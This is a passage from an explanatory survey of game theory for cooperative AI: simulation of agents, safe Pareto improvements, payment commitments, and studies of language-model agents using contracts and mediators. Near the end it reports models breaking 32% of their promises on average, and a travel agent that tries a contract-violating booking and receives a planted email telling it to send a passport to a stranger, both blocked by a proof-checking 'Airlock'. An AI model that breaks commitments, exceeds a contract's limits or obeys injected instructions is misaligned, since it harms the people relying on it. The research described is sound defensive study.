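Without simulation, the column player plays Left, which is better for him in either row. The row player answers with Down and gets 2. If he expects her to simulate him, he can commit to Right, because he knows that she will see his choice and answer with Up. She then gets 1 and he gets 2.

Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which one of them protects his share with a password. Ordinarily the other would not try to guess it, because a wrong guess means jail. But if she can cheaply simulate his choice of password, she will steal the money. He foresees this and declines to start the business.

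There are practical obstacles too. The other party may run different code from the code it has shown. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from reality, which may become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. An agent that cannot tell has its own reason to be trustworthy. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a recipient who has just received 30 and may wonder whether she is only a simulation that the sender is running to decide whether to give. If she is, returning the money leads the sender to pay her real counterpart. Philosophers disagree about how much weight she should give this possibility.

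### When simulation reveals only probabilities

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study simulation that reveals an agent's probabilities but not its action, because an AI agent may use a source of randomness that nobody else can predict. Such simulation does not help in the trust game. Suppose the recipient submits a program that always returns the money. She could replace it with one that returns the money two thirds of the time, since a sender who has already paid for the simulation would still give. But then the sender never recovers the cost of simulating, so he does not simulate, and the outcome is the same as without simulation. The paper shows that this kind of simulation cannot make both players better off in any game where the simulated agent sees the other's action before choosing its own.

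It can help if the simulating player is able to trust by degrees. Here an investor decides how far to trust a borrower's program, which cannot tell full trust from partial trust (payoffs in thousands of dollars, the investor's first):

| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **No trust** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

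If the program cooperates less than about 88% of the time, the investor prefers partial trust, which is worse for the borrower, so she has a reason not to go below 88%. At that rate, full trust still earns him almost 6 on average, which leaves him a profit that can pay for a cheap simulation. In the resulting equilibrium, she mostly submits the 88% program and occasionally one that always defects. He sometimes simulates and sometimes extends partial trust without simulating.

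A simulation that reveals less can also be more useful. If the business partner's program draws its password at random, a simulation that shows only probabilities does not reveal the password. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games where seeing probabilities helps both players but seeing actions does not. Neither kind of simulation is better in general, and deciding whether seeing probabilities helps in a given game is NP-hard.

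### Giving up options in turn

Players who cannot read or run each other's code may still be able to take turns giving up options, as in Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing whole actions does not lead to cooperation. If the row player gives up defection first, the column player gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by giving it up too. He would therefore keep it, so she does not give it up in the first place.

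Being able to rule out mixed strategies lets players commit in smaller steps. Suppose each player sets a binding limit on its probability of defecting, and they take turns halving their limits. After the first player cuts hers from 1 to 1/2, the second gets 3 + 1 − 3/2 = 2.5 if he stops there, leaving his at 1. If both continue, their payoffs approach 3. Continuing is also worth more than stopping at every later step, provided each player stops once the other does. This works only if there is no known last step. Whoever had to make the final cut would get nothing in return and would refuse, so the other would refuse the cut before it, and so on back to the first.

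### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022, is a change to the game that the players agree on in advance and that leaves each of them at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it. The players do not need to agree on a particular outcome, whereas in the schemes above they have one in mind, such as mutual cooperation.

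Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst result comes when both dare. In their version the column player can also concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

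The column player never concedes, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, 8, and the players can make use of that. They agree that each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they have written will determine what they really do. If she writes "dare" and he writes "swerve", for example, he concedes, which gives her 8, and she pays him 3 of it. The agreement changes the payoffs as follows:

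| What they choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| She dares, he swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| She swerves, he dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves each player's reasons for daring or swerving unchanged, so one can expect them to choose as before. No outcome is worse for either player. If both dare, the players use a lottery between really daring and really swerving. The agreement keeps this bad result because removing the danger altogether would make daring more attractive, and the players might then choose differently.

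The argument assumes that players ignore an action if another is always better, and that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study how hard it is to find safe improvements from assumptions like these. If one allows arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related, checking whether one game safely improves on another is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases. For the two assumptions above and some other natural ones, repeatedly applying a few simple rules finds, in polynomial time, every safe improvement that follows. For example, one rule uses how a first game relates to a second, and how the second relates to a third, to infer how the first relates to the third.

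### Too many equilibria

A common objection to conditional commitments is that they can sustain too many different equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs can sustain mutual cooperation, but they can also sustain an arrangement in which the row player defects half the time and the column player always cooperates. The row player then gets 3.5 on average and the column player gets 1.5, which is still more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. If the row player submits a program that enforces this arrangement and the column player submits one that enforces the reverse, both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn of this kind of failure, in which each player aims for an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself and the resulting strategies do not form an equilibrium. Learning does not reliably solve the problem. They cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms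 ended in mutual defection, both in repeated games and in program games.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Safe Pareto improvements avoid part of this problem. In the Chicken example, both players can accept the agreement even if each is convinced that the other will swerve. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes how programs can also make such agreements. The programs "renegotiate" if their default actions would lead to a wasteful outcome, replacing it with one that is better for everyone.

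Such improvements do not always exist. If the column player cannot concede, every outcome of the Chicken game except mutual daring gives the players a total of 6, the most they can get. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that no agreement of this kind can then safely improve the game, even if the players can pay each other.

When several safe improvements exist, the players also have to choose among them. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements more common but also made the players' interests harder to reconcile, since money can shift the gains from one player to the other. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma also have to bargain over which improvement to adopt, because the equal arrangement (3 each) and the unequal one (3.5 and 1.5) are both safe improvements on mutual defection.

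## Commitments to pay, and binding agreements between AI agents

A player can also influence others through outcome-conditional payments, which are binding promises to pay another player if a stated outcome occurs. Everyone remains free to choose any action, and nobody has to read anyone's code. The parties only need to be able to verify the outcome afterwards.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such contract is enough. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other 2:

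| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the other defects, those payoffs are 2 and 1. Both players therefore cooperate, and neither pays the other.

The contract has to bind both players. If only the row player promises to pay, the column player can still get 4 by defecting while she cooperates. In the only equilibrium, each player then cooperates half the time, and on average she gets 1.5 and he gets 2.5.

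### What a leader gains by paying

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who can commit to a strategy and to payments at the same time. If she commits to a single action, her problem is simple. For each cell of the table, she works out the smallest payment that makes the follower willing to play his part, and then chooses the cell that leaves her with the most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without the contract, her main options are:

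- Both cooperate. He could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting, so she pays him 1 and keeps 2.
- She defects and he cooperates. He could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, so she pays him 1 and keeps 3.
- Both defect. She pays nothing and gets 1.

Her best commitment is to defect and pay him to cooperate. He ends up with 1, as he would under mutual defection, and together they get 4 instead of the 6 they could have had.

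A leader who can mix needs one linear program per follower action, as in the 2006 algorithm, with an extra variable for the follower's expected payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which she needs both tools (her payoff comes first in each cell):

| Follower's action | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
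| **Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader wants the follower to play Left while she plays Bottom. If she used only payments, she would have to pay him 2 to give up Middle, which would leave her with nothing. If she used only a mixed strategy, she could make Middle unattractive by sometimes playing Top, but he would still prefer Right to Left. Her best plan is to play Top a third of the time and pay him 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three of his actions are then worth 2/3 to him, he breaks the tie in her favor, and she gets 1/3 on average.

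With more players, the difficulty depends on who can commit and whether the leader can send the others private recommendations:

| Setting | Single action plus payments | Mixed strategy plus payments |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Three players who commit in turn | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more players, only the leader commits | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any number of players, the leader sends recommendations | Polynomial | Polynomial |

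The third setting is hard even if the leader has only one action and only chooses the payments, because the other players play a game among themselves. With or without payments, finding the best mixed commitment in a two-player game is NP-hard if the follower has private information, but not if only the leader does. Recommendations do not remove this difficulty.

### When everyone can make offers

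Economists have long hoped that people who can make binding deals will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, one that leaves no gains unclaimed. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that this can fail even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write and enforce. In their example, two people can each contribute to a public good:

| | Contribute | Don't |
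|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, both would be willing to contribute. But these promises are not best responses to each other. Given the column player's promise, the row player does better to offer him slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for each contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs become:

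| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Don't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Her offer makes contributing unattractive to her, since she would have to pay him if she did. He can see that she will not contribute, so his best choice is to contribute alone. She gets 2.9 instead of 2, and their total falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. In two-player games, an outcome can be an equilibrium with definite offers only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. In the public goods game, the solo payoff is 3 for each player, and no outcome gives both of them 3. Players therefore choose their offers at random in every equilibrium, and every equilibrium is inefficient. Allowing offers can even eliminate an efficient equilibrium that existed without them. The Prisoner's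 Dilemma with the payoffs used so far narrowly avoids this problem because mutual cooperation gives each player exactly its solo payoff of 3.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, respond by changing how the players make offers. In each round, every player publicly binds itself to further payments, up to a small cap for each outcome. It can promise the money to another player or promise to destroy it. The players then vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the payments promised so far. One of the paper's examples is this game:

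| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without payments, both play A and get 0. If both played B, they would get 7 in total, but the column player would lose 3. If the row player could make only one offer, she would have no reason to promise more than 1, which is enough to make mutual B an equilibrium but leaves him with −2. With a cap of 1 per round, she can promise him another 1 in each of six rounds. They then stop making promises and play B, for payoffs of 4 and 3. If either deviates, both immediately stop making promises and play A. The cap makes this threat credible because neither player can change the payoffs enough in one round to keep mutual A from being an equilibrium.

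Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in any finite game that starts from a "non-degenerate" equilibrium, roughly one that survives small changes in the payoffs. For a small enough cap, the players can reach the highest possible total payoff and divide it in any way that gives each of them strictly more than the original equilibrium did. Most equilibria meet this condition, but it excludes some games. In one excluded game, both players get 5 in an equilibrium that depends on a tie. One player can break the tie with an arbitrarily small promise and force an outcome that gives her 9 and the other player 2.

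The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but does not guarantee that players will find it. They still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and the offer stage may add bad equilibria. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split, for players who have not agreed on anything else. They also point out that any player can stop after the first round, so the new equilibria cannot be much worse than the old ones.

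The order of commitments also matters when one party has information that the other needs. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, considers a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective and a customer who does not. Suppose half the products are defective and worthless, the rest are worth 15 to the customer, the price is 10, and each sale earns the shopkeeper 4. Without a guarantee, he recommends every product, so she ignores his advice. She buys nothing, because a product is worth only 7.5 to her on average. If he guarantees a full refund for defects, he loses 6 on each defective product he sells. He then recommends only sound products, and she can trust him. A customer can also commit to a payment, for example by offering a technician a tip for a successful repair.

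Geffner compares the best and worst equilibria by the two parties' total payoff, depending on who commits first:

| Who commits first | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | As good as always taking the best single action | May be inefficient |
| The person who decides | Can be worse than without payments | Always efficient |
| Both at once | Can be worse than without payments | May be inefficient |

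No order guarantees both a good worst case and an efficient best case. The results also assume that someone can verify the facts afterwards, such as whether the product was defective.

### Contracts and mediators between language models

Whether AI agents can use such agreements is an empirical question. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this at FOCAL together with the University of Toronto and other institutions. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points and did not name the games, of which there were four:

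- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting drives both players down to 2.
- A trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.
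- A public goods game in which three players can contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally.

The models played these games without any mechanism and under four mechanisms. With repetition, they had an 80% chance of meeting the same partner again after each round. With reputation, they met new partners and saw those partners' records. In one version, the records also covered the partners' earlier partners.

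The other two mechanisms rely on commitment. A mediator chooses an action for every player who delegates to it, following a public plan that depends on how many players delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so nobody can exploit a player who delegates. A contract sets a payment for each action, which the player taking that action either makes to the others or receives from them. If each defector must pay the other player 2, the payments cancel when both defect, so this contract has the same effect as the one at the start of this section.

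Each model designed and proposed a mediator or contract. The players then voted for every proposal they approved of, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it, whereas each player decided for itself whether to delegate to a winning mediator.

In theory, all the mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, at least when repetition and reputation are likely enough to continue and players see enough of the past. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. In practice, the results differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates:

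| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, also partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

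The ranking of the mechanisms depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts, mediators and repetition had similar average payoffs of 1.84, 1.83 and 1.77 out of 2. Contracts had their clearest lead in the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did best, at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for mediators and 8.7 for contracts. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single combination.

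In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players then signed the winning contracts at even higher rates. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Most models did worse in the trust game, with success rates between 50% and 67%. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest.

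A contract can also hurt someone who signs it. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have gotten if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied greatly between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

The column "After selection" comes from a simulation of users who gradually switch to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares, and over 1,000 steps each share grows or shrinks according to the model's payoff against the current population. Without a mechanism, this drives out the more cooperative models, but with repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperate poorly disappear and cooperation becomes nearly universal. The models do not change in this simulation, so it does not show what would happen if developers trained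 them for higher payoffs.

The experiments also do not test enforcement. Once all players have signed a contract, the software applies it to their scores, so an agent cannot refuse to pay, conceal what it did or dispute what the contract means. Only repetition needs no enforcement, which makes its result after selection more impressive. Tewolde and colleagues leave dilemmas with several moves, and agents built or trained for a specific purpose, to future work.

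### Who enforces the agreement

Other groups have studied what CoopEval takes for granted. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model cross a board of colored squares. Each step cost a chip of the matching color, and each player started with chips mostly of one color, so the players often needed each other's chips. They could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average they broke 32% of them, by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

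The players could also negotiate a binding contract before the game. In the formal version, a separate judge model turned their conversation into a list of squares and who would pay for each. Both players had to approve the list, and a program then transferred the chips. In the natural-language version, the conversation was the contract, and the judge reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the next move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games with formal contracts, 61% without a contract, and 46% with natural-language contracts.

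Vague wording does not seem to be the main reason. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four, so they had to arrange the rest during play. Players with natural-language contracts proposed only half as many further deals as those with formal contracts. When they turned one down, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under formal contracts.

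Players using the formal contract have to trust the judge only once and can check its work before they accept, while those using the natural-language contract have to trust the judge throughout the game. Disputes over facts don't arise under either contract, because the game records every move. The study is also small, since most models had only one run per board and no model played with a different one.

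An agent with real tools and money may be able to cause harm that no later payment can undo. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, therefore propose to block breaches before they happen. The parties write their contract in a formal language. Before using a tool, for instance to make a payment, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Nobody has to trust the agent, which does the sometimes difficult work of finding a proof, because proofs are easy to check.

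In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel is rated 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the agency's €300 fee without asking the family.

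Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds whatever the agent intends. The guarantee depends on the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does, and it doesn't help if the contract's terms are wrong. For terms with no formal definition, such as whether a hotel is good, the parties choose an AI model in advance and agree to accept its verdict as the truth. The system so far covers one agent under one contract, so it does not address how two agents would bargain over the terms.

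Someone also has to run the software that enforces a commitment. The Airlock can run on anyone's computer, because both parties can verify which software is running. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, spreads that work across those computers. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues urged AI researchers to study commitments on blockchains, where programs already face attackers with a great deal of money at stake. The group included researchers from the blockchain company Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation.

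Their paper gives as much weight to the risks as to the proposal. A blockchain carries out the agreements written into it, but someone still decides the order. That party can see other people's transactions before they take effect, simulate the results, and insert a trade just before or after them. Agents may also compete to commit first, for example by flooding the network so that rival commitments arrive late.

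A blockchain also cannot easily confirm that an agent is running the program it committed to. Cryptographic proofs can confirm this, but in 2023 they worked only for models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made those models run 10 to 20 times slower. Monitoring agents and penalizing breaches takes less computation, but it fails if a single breach is worth more to the agent than the penalty.

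Even a perfectly enforced agreement can rest on false information. A blockchain can pay a refund if a product is defective, but someone has to report whether it is, and that person may have a reason to lie.
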